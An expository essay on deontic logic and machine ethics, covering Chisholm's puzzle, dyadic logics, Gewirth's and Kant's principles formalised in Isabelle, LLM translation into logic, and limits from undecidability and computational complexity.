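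Mally's collapse of "ought" into "is" doesn't happen here. Suppose Nigel breaks his promise in the actual world and keeps it in the only acceptable world. Then he ought to keep it but doesn't, so what ought to be the case need not be the case. He also breaks it although it isn't true that he ought to, so what is the case need not be what ought to be the case.

Standard deontic logic is also decidable, so an algorithm can tell for every formula whether it is a theorem. The theorems are exactly the formulas that are true in every world of every model. Suppose a formula has *n* parts, counting the whole formula as one of them, and is false somewhere in some model. If we merge all the worlds that agree about the truth of all *n* parts, the formula will still be false somewhere in the merged model. That model has at most 2ⁿ worlds, because there are only 2ⁿ ways to assign "true" or "false" to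 *n* parts. The algorithm therefore only has to check models up to that size. There are finitely many of these if we ignore letters that the formula doesn't contain, so the search always ends. For a formula with ten parts, it would cover models with up to 1,024 worlds, which nobody would do in practice.

Some of the theorems are disputed. If "p → q" is a theorem, then so is "O(p → q)", and the first principle gives "Op → Oq". Whatever follows logically from something obligatory is therefore also obligatory. In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out that, by this rule, someone who ought to mail a letter also ought to mail it or burn it. They could then fulfil an obligation by burning the letter, which seems odd. Defenders answer that the conclusion is true but misleading, because nobody who knew that the letter ought to be mailed would say only that it ought to be mailed or burned. This reply seems fair,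 since burning the letter still breaks the original obligation.

Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox is harder to explain away. Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If we write this as "it ought to be that someone has robbed Smith and Jones helps him", it follows that it ought to be that someone has robbed Smith. But in an ideal world there would have been no robbery, and Smith would need no help.

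The ban on conflicts causes problems too, because people sometimes promise one friend that they will be at a meeting and another that they won't. Dropping the second principle allows both obligations, but the remaining rules then make everything else obligatory as well. If j means that the person is at the meeting, the promises give Oj and O(not-j). Since "not-j → (j → q)" is a tautology, O(not-j) gives O(j → q), and Oj then gives Oq, whatever q is. A program using these rules could therefore derive from the two promises that the person ought to burn the building down. Logicians have built weaker systems that block this, for example by not allowing two obligations to be combined into one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such systems can also lose harmless inferences. For example, if someone ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if they visit, it may no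 longer follow that they ought to give him the letter.

### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published an example that standard deontic logic can't represent properly:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

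These statements are consistent, and none follows from the others. The third describes a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when someone violates another obligation. Any useful moral code has many of these, such as duties to apologise or pay compensation.

Let g be "Jones goes" and t be "Jones tells them". The four statements translate most literally as Og, O(g → t), not-g → O(not-t), and not-g. The first two imply Ot and the last two imply O(not-t), which are inconsistent in this logic, so the translation turns four consistent statements into a contradiction.

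We could write both conditionals in the same form. If the third statement becomes O(not-g → not-t), it follows from Og, because "g → (not-g → not-t)" is a tautology. But a duty to help the neighbours surely doesn't imply anything about what to tell them if Jones stays at home. If the second statement becomes g → Ot instead, it follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go, since a material conditional with a false first half is true. So each translation makes the statements either inconsistent or redundant.

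Dyadic deontic logic has an operator with two places. O(q | p) means "given p, it ought to be that q", and in a version that Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, it is true when q holds in all the best worlds in which p holds. An unconditional obligation is one that holds in the best worlds of all. Suppose that we rank four worlds:

| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Yes | Yes |
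| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 (worst) | No | Yes |

Jones goes in the best world, so he ought to go. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so O(t | g) is true. In the best world where he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them, so O(not-t | not-g) is true. If the actual world is the third or the fourth, all four of Chisholm's statements are true. They are also independent. For example, swapping the third and fourth worlds makes only the third statement false, and swapping the first two makes only the second false.

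The drawback is that we can't always derive an unconditional obligation from a conditional one, even when the condition is met. Jones isn't going, and given that, he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is. Yet in this model he still has an unconditional obligation to tell them, because he tells them in the best world, and this is bad advice for a man who has decided to stay at home.

Some philosophers prefer to let the facts trigger the obligation, so that not-g and O(not-t | not-g) together imply O(not-t). James Forrester's 1984 example shows a problem with this rule. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and that he is going to kill her. The rule then implies that he ought to kill her gently. Since killing her gently entails killing her, standard deontic logic adds that he ought to kill her, but his intention to kill her shouldn't create a duty to do so.

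A compromise allows the step only when the condition is true and nobody can change it any more. While Jones can still catch the train, he ought to go and to tell his neighbours he is coming. Once the last train has left, the best worlds still open to him are ones in which he doesn't tell them, so he ought not to. Doe can still refrain from killing his mother, so no duty to kill her gently arises. This handles both examples well, but a program that uses it needs to know which facts people can still change, as well as which are true.

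### Consequences of supplied norms

In a dyadic logic, someone has to supply the ranking of worlds. In the case of Ann and Ben, ranking worlds by total benefit makes "the chooser ought to take A" true, while ranking them by the smaller benefit makes "the chooser ought to take B" true. The theorems of the logic hold on both rankings, so neither conclusion follows from them alone. Without norms or rankings, a program can derive only formal results, such as that the chooser doesn't have both a duty to take A and a duty not to.

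The Swedish logician Stig Kanger defined obligation in terms of necessity. He added a constant *d*, meaning "all normative demands are met", and defined "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if *d*, then p". He also assumed that *d* is possible. "Ought implies can" then becomes a theorem, because anything that necessarily accompanies something possible is itself possible. The definition simplifies the logic but doesn't remove the need for moral inputs, because somebody still has to specify the demands.

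Given a list of norms, these logics can show what else the norms require and whether they conflict. This is useful when the list is long, because people who accept every norm may not have noticed that two of them conflict. Researchers have used theorem provers to automate these derivations. But if a prover finds a conflict, the logic alone doesn't determine which norm to give up.

### Gensler's formal ethics

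The American philosopher Harry Gensler built his book *Formal Ethics* (1996) around the demand for consistency. Most deontic logics deal with relations between obligations, but Gensler's system also covers a person's beliefs, desires and actions. Its four main axioms require people to practise what they preach, to evaluate similar cases similarly, to be consistent in their beliefs and aims, and to take the necessary means to their ends. He intended the axioms to be acceptable to supporters of many moral theories, and didn't claim they were a complete theory of right and wrong.

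Gensler words his axioms as bans on combinations, such as "Don't combine believing that you ought to do something with not doing it", rather than as conditionals such as "If you believe you ought to do something, do it". Someone who believes that he ought to murder his neighbour can obey the conditional only by committing murder, but he can obey the ban by giving up the belief. The difference resembles that between p → Oq and O(p → q), which caused trouble in Chisholm's puzzle.

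The axioms lead to a version of the golden rule. Suppose Nigel breaks a promise to Smith but is unwilling for anyone to break a promise to him in an exactly similar situation. If he practises what he preaches, he must think that breaking the promise is all right. If he evaluates similar cases similarly, he must also think it would be all right for someone to break such a promise to him. He must then be willing for them to do so, and since he isn't, he is inconsistent. He can become consistent either by keeping his promise or by ceasing to mind when others break theirs to him, and the axioms don't determine which he should do.

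Both programs for Ann and Ben pass Gensler's test of similar cases, since each gives the corresponding verdict if Ann and Ben change places. A program that always favoured Ann for being Ann would fail, because Gensler doesn't allow proper names in the description of what makes two cases similar. But a program that always favoured the taller person could pass, because height is a general property and formal ethics has no definition of which general properties are morally relevant. Someone who thinks tall people should get more, and sincerely accepts that he should get less if he were short, can satisfy all four axioms.

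## Moral principles derived and checked by theorem provers

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. The user enters definitions, axioms and a statement to prove, and the program accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of a logic. Several researchers have used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to work on moral principles with much more content than Gensler's four axioms. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can express "all" and "some" about properties and purposes as well as individual things.

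A proof that Isabelle accepts shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, but not that the axioms are true. Isabelle would verify either program's verdict for Ann and Ben if given that program's standard as an axiom.

Isabelle also comes with search tools. Sledgehammer passes a problem to automatic provers, which look for a proof. Nitpick looks for a small model in which all the axioms are true. If it finds one, the axioms are consistent, and if the conclusion is false in that model, it doesn't follow from them.

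### Adding obligation to a prover

Isabelle has no built-in "ought". *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework for adding one. LogiKEy treats a sentence as a function that takes a possible world and returns "true" or "false". "It ought to be that p" is then a function that returns "true" for a world when p is true in every world acceptable from that world. Since this is an ordinary definition in higher-order logic, all of Isabelle's tools work on it, and a user can replace one deontic logic with another by changing the definitions.

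LogiKEy has three layers, with the logics at the bottom, a moral or legal theory in the middle and particular cases at the top. A bad result in a particular case may lead the user to revise the theory or even the logic. For example, European data protection law requires a company to process personal data lawfully and erase any data it has processed unlawfully. Benzmüller and colleagues added a duty to keep the data if the processing was lawful, and the fact that a company had processed Peter's data unlawfully. These statements have the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle about Jones and his neighbours.

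In standard deontic logic, the automatic provers derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. They also proved that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought to keep the data, and that there is an obligation to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. These conclusions followed correctly from a bad translation of the law into logic. In a dyadic deontic logic, which attaches each duty to a condition, Nitpick found a model of the rules and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary.

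### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to avoid contradicting themselves, accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. The agent reasons in the first person:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to pursue it.
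3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, so other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so every such agent has it too.

Gewirth's "dialectically necessary method" sets out what agents must accept from their own point of view, given what acting involves. He did not claim at the outset that the agent's purposes really are good. The argument has been controversial for decades, but it has committed defenders. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld looks back on an academic career centred on analysing and defending it.

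*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) encodes the argument in Isabelle. The encoding combines a dyadic deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "now". Kaplan's best-known example is "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. In the encoding, a context consists of a speaker and a world, and a sentence is valid if it is true in every context. This kind of validity represents what every agent must accept from their own point of view.

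An agent, by definition, is someone who acts on some purpose. A person has a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with their having it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller then add nine axioms to the logic:

| Topic | Axioms in words |
|---|---|
| Agency | Anyone who is an agent counts as one from every perspective |
| Goodness | Whatever purpose someone acts on is good for them |
| | If a purpose is good for someone and they need something to achieve it, having that thing is also good for them |
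| | If something is possible, then, given that it is necessarily good for someone, it ought to be the case |
| Freedom and well-being | Everyone needs them for every purpose |
| | It is possible for anyone to have them |
| | It is possible for anyone to lack them |
| Obligation | If something ought to be the case, it ought to be that it is possible |
| Interference | Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is not actually possible |

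Isabelle can verify the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. Nitpick also showed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one context, one individual and two worlds. That rules out the problem in the data protection example, where a contradiction made everything provable.

The work exposed premises Gewirth had left unstated, including the third axiom about goodness and the axiom about interference. It also showed that "ought implies can" was too weak for the argument. That whatever ought to be the case is possible is already a theorem of Carmo and Jones's logic, but Gewirth needs the stronger principle that it ought to be possible. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller point out that the stronger principle is closer to what he wrote, since he held that someone who ought to do something ought to be free to do it.

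### Where the ought comes in

The proof begins with someone acting on a purpose. The first two axioms about goodness, together with the axiom that everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose, imply that freedom and well-being are good for that person. The third axiom about goodness then introduces the first obligation, by converting "this is necessarily good for me" into "this ought to be the case". From there, the axiom about obligation gives "it ought to be that this is possible", and the axiom about interference gives "it ought to be that nobody interferes", which is the definition of a right.

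The other eight axioms are not enough, because they can all be true in a model where nothing is obligatory and nobody has a right to anything. People in such a model still act on purposes, value them and need freedom and well-being to achieve them. The axiom about obligation is also true there, because it only applies when something ought to be the case. The third axiom about goodness is the only one that cannot be true in this model, so it is the bridge premise that Hume's law would lead us to look for.

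Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain the axiom as an instrumental obligation, meaning that an agent who sees something as necessarily good ought to bring it about. But the formula doesn't specify who has the obligation. In the comments on the proof, "I ought to pursue my freedom and well-being" becomes an obligation on other people two lines later, and the notation doesn't mark the change. An instrumental obligation doesn't normally carry over to others. A burglar who wants to avoid leaving fingerprints ought to wear gloves, but it doesn't follow that anyone else ought to let him.

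The axiom is also impartial. It applies to everybody from every perspective, so if something is necessarily good for Ben, Ann must accept that it ought to be the case. Gewirth claimed that the last step, from "I have this right" to "every agent has it", is purely logical, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller confirmed this under Kaplan's notion of validity. But the step is easy because the axiom is already impartial. An egoist who grants that his own necessary goods ought to be secured, but not anyone else's, would reject the axiom well before that step.

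### From need to right

Philosophers usually object to the argument's move from needing something to having a right to it. Suppose two shipwrecked swimmers reach a plank that can support only one of them. Each needs it in order to do anything in the future. Each may fight for it while thinking that the other has just as much reason to fight and is doing nothing wrong.

Gewirth replies that an agent who denies having the right contradicts himself, because he must accept that other people may interfere with his freedom and well-being, yet he also thinks that he must have both. The swimmer can answer that it is consistent to think that the other swimmer may take the plank and that he must have it himself. He means that no duty forbids the other swimmer from taking it, and that he himself will die without it.

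A second Gewirthian reply is that the objection misunderstands what Gewirth is arguing, which is only that agents have to claim rights to what they necessarily need, not that needs create rights. This is a fair answer to anyone who simply insists that needs and rights are different things. But it doesn't answer the swimmers example, which is about what an agent has to claim. Each swimmer seems able to act, and to value his life as much as anyone does, without claiming anything from the other.

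A more modest defence starts from the idea behind human rights law that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. If agents need freedom and well-being for everything they do, these rights should plausibly protect at least those two things. This version is much easier to accept, but it starts from a moral premise instead of deriving one from action. Isabelle can't be used to settle the disagreement about the swimmers, but the formal proof shows exactly which axiom defenders have to justify.

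### Kant's universal law as a formula

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells people to act only on maxims that they could at the same time will to become universal laws. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, adds a version of this formula to Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle, in about 100 lines of code. Singh represents a maxim as circumstances C, an act A and a goal G, as in "when I need cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". The formula uses three definitions:

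- Someone wills a maxim if they perform A in every world in which C holds.
- A maxim is effective if G comes about exactly when the person wills the maxim.
- A maxim is not universalisable if it would not be effective when everyone willed it.

The formula then prohibits any maxim that isn't universalisable. For example, if everybody who needed cash made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending, and a false promise would no longer bring in any money. This follows Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, under which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everybody did it. An older interpretation rules out only acts that would become impossible, which makes it hard to explain what is wrong with killing, since people could still kill each other even if everybody did it.

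Nitpick found a countermodel showing that the formula doesn't follow from the deontic logic alone. Singh needed this result because a formula that was already a theorem would be too weak to be Kant's. The countermodel also means the formula is a moral premise that Singh supplied, like the standard in the two programs for Ann and Ben.

Singh tests the system on lies and jokes. Singh defines a lie as a maxim of saying something false for a goal that requires someone to believe it, and a joke as one whose goal does not require belief. Singh also assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. Isabelle then proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, as Korsgaard argued.

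Another test is the case of a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard argues that lying to him is permissible because he must be concealing his intentions, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar. Singh encodes several of this argument's assumptions, such as that people don't believe statements they take to be lies. Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible without using those assumptions, which Singh comments in the code are too weak to produce a prohibition. The program therefore reaches the same verdict as Korsgaard but does not check her reasons for it.

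Singh's formula passes all eight tests that Singh designed to measure faithfulness to Kant. An earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the deontic logic without any added formula passes none. Singh used the tests to develop the formula, which makes these results less impressive. One test also requires that obligations never conflict, which is disputed.

During this work Singh found that the formula leads to a contradiction when applied to maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The formula therefore covers only well-formed maxims, whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal. Philosophers had not discussed this restriction, so it is a good example of what a proof assistant can contribute.

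The restriction is harder to write in symbols. In the published definition, "if C, then G" and "if C, then the person does A" must both be false in every world. If "if" has the same meaning as in the definition of willing, C holds in every world and the person never does A. There is then no world in which everyone wills the maxim, so it is true by default that the maxim would be ineffective if everyone willed it. Read literally, the formula prohibits every well-formed maxim, even one about helping a friend. Either the code differs from the published definition, or the proof that joking is permissible rests on assumptions that conflict with the formula. Requiring each conditional to be false in at least one world would be closer to Singh's explanation in English. Nitpick found a model of the formula, which shows that the formula is consistent but not that it means what Singh intended.

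### How the wording of a maxim changes the verdict

The same behaviour can pass or fail the universal law test depending on how we describe it:

| Description that fails | Description that passes |
|---|---|
| When I need cash, I will make a false promise to get it | When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money |
| When I am a man, I will marry a man, to spend my life with him | When I love a man, I will marry him, to spend my life with him |
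| I will murder the other candidate to get the job | I will destroy a collection of cells to get the job |

The John Doe maxim passes because so few people have that name that lenders would still trust everyone else. Singh thinks it should fail, and describes the difficulty of deciding which circumstances are morally relevant as a limitation of the system. In the marriage example, some critics say that the maxim on the left fails because a world in which all men married men would have no children. Kantians answer that people generally marry for love, so the maxim on the right is correct. That answer seems right, but it depends on knowing what marriage is for, and Singh's program doesn't include that information.

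The example of the cells comes from *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026), which presents a newer logic for the same test. Olson includes only the act and the purpose in maxims, leaving out circumstances to prevent tailoring of the John Doe kind. The logic replaces names with variables, so Karli's plan to make a false promise to Jan for travel money becomes a law on which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Including the purpose helps distinguish murder from surgery. If Karli and Jan are candidates for the same job, killing Jan with a knife to be hired over her fails the test, but a surgeon who cuts Jan with her consent to save her life passes. A murder may still pass if it is described, truly, as "destroys a collection of cells", and Olson acknowledges that the logic assumes someone has described the act properly.

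Both systems also need factual premises, and these can be wrong too. Olson's proof about Karli assumes that people believe promises to repay money only if nobody ever makes a false one. That is too strong, since people keep lending despite a good deal of dishonesty. Olson notes that a more accurate premise would need words such as "few" and "most", which the logic lacks. In another of Olson's examples, Karli never helps anyone because she wants time for leisure. This fails the test, because everybody needs help at some time to stay alive. The logic then derives a duty to help, but the formula expresses a duty to help somebody in order to have leisure time, which is not what Kant meant.

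In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose separating moral principles from facts. A principle and a plan of action together yield a "test proposition", and the plan is ethical only if that proposition is true. For a lie, the test proposition might be that people would still believe the lie if everyone with the same reasons told it. Observation or machine learning can help judge whether the proposition is true, but the principle still needs justification from ethical theory.

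### Translation by language models

Singh and Olson wrote their examples in logical notation themselves, and Singh describes translating real situations into it as an open problem. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) used language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, for this translation. Each of their 103 cases has premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them, all in English. Of these cases, 47 come from bioethics, and the rest involve classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, or notions such as necessity and permission.

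The language model uses LogiKEy to translate the case into a chosen logic. Isabelle checks that the formulas are grammatical and that the premises don't contradict each other, then tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the step where it failed and rewrites the explanation, up to three times. The experiment compared first-order logic, standard deontic logic and two dyadic deontic logics, using GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both old by 2026 standards.

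The best combination was GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, which reached a verified explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). First-order logic did best on common sense and produced few grammatical errors, but it verified fewer explanations overall. Its users have to add a premise to get from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" to "you are permitted to submit it", while standard deontic logic has this step built in. The dyadic logics were more prone to grammatical errors. A logic that allows too many inferences will also verify more explanations, so a higher success rate doesn't by itself make a logic better.

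Isabelle can detect an error of inference, but not a translation that changes a sentence's meaning. Suppose the original sentence is "Nigel ought to pay only if he promised". Someone who adds that he promised and concludes that he ought to pay has made an error of inference, because the sentence allows for other conditions that he may not meet. Isabelle will reject that proof. But if the language model translates the sentence as "if Nigel promised, he ought to pay", Isabelle will accept the proof, because the conclusion follows from the mistranslated premise. Isabelle can detect a missing bracket in a formula, but it can't compare the formula with the English sentence. The success rate of 77.67% therefore doesn't measure how many translations were faithful.

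In one of the bioethics cases, a patient who is severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises include that you should respect others' autonomy and that promoting their well-being is good. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment. None of the four logics has a symbol for one thing being a reason for another. In standard deontic logic, GPT-4o used a single letter for the whole claim that the refusal is a reason not to treat, which removed the claim's connection to what anyone ought to do. Only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a verified explanation, in which each reason became a conditional obligation.

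To reach the conclusion, the model also had to add the premise that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence. Many people would accept this, but it is a moral claim, and the original explanation stated only that the reason not to treat was undercut and the reason to treat remained. The system starts with a conclusion and revises the explanation until the conclusion follows, so it can add whatever premise is missing. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about how the cases should be decided. If the stated conclusion had been that you ought not to give the treatment, Isabelle could have verified that instead, using the premise that even a confused refusal takes precedence.

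## What undecidability and complexity rule out

Isabelle can always finish checking a proof, because a proof has a finite number of steps, but a search for a proof may go on forever if there isn't one. For some kinds of question, no algorithm can answer every case, however fast the computer, and what someone ought to do can depend on the answer to such a question.

The best-known example is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. The problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If we run the program and it stops, we have the answer, but if it is still running after a year, we don't know whether it will ever stop.

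To prove that no algorithm solves the problem, suppose that one does, and call it H. Given any program and any input, H correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".

1. We use H to write a new program, D, which takes the code of a program as its input.
2. D runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
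3. We now run D on its own code. If D stops, H must have output "runs forever", which is wrong. If D runs forever, H must have output "stops", which is also wrong.

H is therefore wrong about D, so no algorithm is right about every program.

### The guard and the railway switch

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turned this into a moral problem. They start from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another, and there may be no good option. In other versions, an agent goes wrong because someone might have a change of heart, or because nobody knows that the switch has rusted. Their last version removes all these difficulties.

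An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch, and workers are repairing one of the tracks. A robot guard must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a trolley onto that track, and must eventually release her otherwise. She hands over the complete source code, nothing in the story is random, and the robot has no time limit. The code always determines which of the two choices is right.

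Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm makes the right choice in every case, even if the engineer promises that her software is fast. "Fast" means that for some constant *c*, the software needs at most *c* × *n* + *c* steps for an input of *n* symbols. To see why this doesn't help, take any program B and any input y for it. From these we can write switch software that does the following with an input of *n* symbols:

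1. It runs B on y for *n* steps.
2. If B stops within those *n* steps, it sends the trolley towards the workers.
3. If not, it sends the trolley down the safe track.

Every run of this software ends quickly, but the software has an input that endangers the workers if and only if B eventually stops on y. A robot that judged all switch software correctly could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

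The robot can find out what the software does with any particular input by running it, but there are infinitely many inputs. If the software is dangerous, testing them one by one will eventually reveal this, but if it is safe, the testing will never end. A robot that holds the engineer while it searches will therefore treat every guilty engineer correctly but never release an innocent one.

If the robot also searched for proofs of safety, it could release some innocent engineers, but not all of them. If a robot could eventually release every innocent engineer and no guilty ones, we could run it alongside the search for a dangerous input. One of the two would always produce a result, so together they would decide every case, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable.

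Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require makers of autonomous machines to prove that their software meets its specification, in a form that a program like Isabelle can check. This helps because checking a proof always finishes. The engineer could also make her own program easy to verify by adding a final instruction that blocks the dangerous setting, whatever the rest of the program computes. But a guard who holds everyone without a proof will hold some people whose software is safe, and whether that is acceptable is a moral question.

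### One case and all cases

Undecidability is a property of the whole collection of cases. The question about any single piece of switch software is trivially decidable, as it is for the list of a thousand moral cases, so the theorem doesn't imply that a particular engineer's guilt can't be established.

Still, every algorithm for this task gives a wrong answer, or no answer, in infinitely many cases, so no manufacturer can truthfully promise a guard that never fails. This result doesn't establish how often those cases would come up in practice. Englert and colleagues point out that even "most programs" is hard to define, because there are infinitely many programs and their proportions depend on how we encode them.

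The undecidability theorem doesn't by itself show how well a human guard would do. Suppose the software sends a trolley towards the workers if it ever finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number. A human guard with neither a proof nor a counterexample is in the same position as a robot that has neither. The theorem applies to people too if an algorithm could reproduce human reasoning. Otherwise it doesn't apply to them, but that is no reason to think they can judge every program correctly.

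### Passamonti's drone

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the halting problem. The argument is about machines that learn their moral principles from examples of human behaviour, such as a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. When civilians gather near an airbase it is about to strike, the drone has to work out whether to continue. If the calculation never ends, the drone will carry out the planned strike without having decided to.

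Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. Passamonti argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible, whereas a human operator would always decide, and concludes that the drone cannot be a moral agent because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in the time available.

The halting problem does not rule out checking whether the drone's program will stop. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops, but a checker for the drone only has to be right about the drone's program. Many programs can easily be proved to stop. For example, designers could add a timer that aborts the mission if the drone has not reached a decision within five seconds.

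Passamonti doubts that anyone could check the drone, on the grounds that nobody can understand principles learned in this way. But a neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of arithmetical operations on each input, so it always produces an output, even if nobody understands why it produces that one. A larger system that calls the network repeatedly might never stop, but a timer would prevent that too. And the drone might always reach a decision even if nobody could prove that it would.

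Aborting because time has run out can still be a moral decision, it seems. An officer who calls off a strike because he can't establish in time who is standing near the target seems to be acting well. The designers have to choose the default, and what matters is whether it is a good one. A timer guarantees an answer, but the answer may be wrong, as in the railway example.

It is also doubtful that a moral agent must decide in every case. People freeze, faint and put things off until it is too late, and we don't usually conclude that they were never moral agents. It is more plausible that someone who fails to decide isn't acting morally on that occasion, but it wouldn't follow that a machine that sometimes fails to decide can never act morally.

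### Problems that take too long

A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. Complexity theory studies how the steps or memory a problem requires grow with the size *n* of the input, usually in the worst case. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in a polynomial number of steps. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon exceeds what any computer can handle.

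| Class | Yes-or-no questions that belong to it |
|---|---|
| P | An algorithm can find the answer in a polynomial number of steps |
| NP | When the answer is yes, there is evidence for it that an algorithm can check in a polynomial number of steps |
| PSPACE | An algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give us a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. "PSPACE-hard" and "PSPACE-complete" are defined the same way, with PSPACE in place of NP.

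*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how hard it is to do what consequentialism, rule-based ethics and virtue ethics require. Stenseke assumes that the computer is an ordinary one, the problem is precisely stated and solutions must be exact. Like most computer scientists, Stenseke also assumes that P and NP are different, which implies that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

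Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Stenseke first supposes that an oracle instantly supplies the value of any outcome, so prediction takes no time. Finding the best single action is then easy, because we only have to look at each action once, but the problem becomes difficult when we can combine actions.

Suppose a carer can give a patient a meal, a pill and a bath, each at most once. There are seven possible combinations: three with one action, three with two and one with all three. But the pill may only work on an empty stomach, so the order matters too. There are 3 plans with one action, 3 × 2 = 6 with two and 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 with three, which makes 15. In general, *n* actions allow 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and the number of ordered plans grows even faster:

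| Possible actions | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that evaluated a billion plans a second would take about a hundredth of a second for ten actions and about 210 years for twenty. It would have to evaluate every plan, because any plan it left out might be the best. This assumes that actions can affect each other in any way. If the value of a plan were the sum of the values of its actions, the carer could look at each action once and include only those with a positive value.

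Real agents also have no oracle, so they have to predict outcomes. One way is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence the probability of which others. Stenseke gives an example in which rain and public holidays affect how stressed train operators are, which affects the chance of a runaway trolley. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them. It is easy if the events form a simple chain, but real events may not. If an agent can observe only part of a changing situation, choosing the best policy is PSPACE-complete when it looks a limited number of steps ahead, and undecidable when there is no limit.

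### Rules and virtues

Following rules seems easier, since a machine with a stored response for every situation could look up what to do. Stenseke reports a result by Lindner and colleagues that checking a plan against certain deontological principles, which judge actions in themselves, takes time proportional to the plan's size. The corresponding check for utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete.

But looking up a rule works only if the machine recognises the situation and the rule suits every situation of that kind. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways that nobody has listed.

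Applying the golden rule can require information that is harder to get than the computation is to run. Someone who checks two actions against five preferences of their own needs only ten comparisons, but a judge who would hate to go to prison could then never send anyone there. Checking both actions against five preferences for each of eight billion people takes 80 billion comparisons, which a computer could do fairly quickly. It would be much harder to find out what all those people prefer and how each action would affect them.

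Some theories also require rules to be justified, for example by everyone's joint interest. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard in general. Logics of obligation are also hard to compute with, since reasoning with possible worlds is often PSPACE-complete. Stenseke mentions a deontic logic that avoids this, but it can express only very simple statements.

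More computing power doesn't always lead to better behaviour, though. Suppose two selfish players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, and both know how many rounds there will be. Each player does better by betraying the other in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Stenseke cites a proof by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

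Stenseke associates virtue ethics with learning, because a virtuous character develops through experience. The relevant resource is then the number of examples a learner needs to come close enough to the right answers. Stenseke points out that the examples can be arbitrarily bad, and that learning from any examples raises the problem of induction, the question of why past cases should be a guide to new ones.

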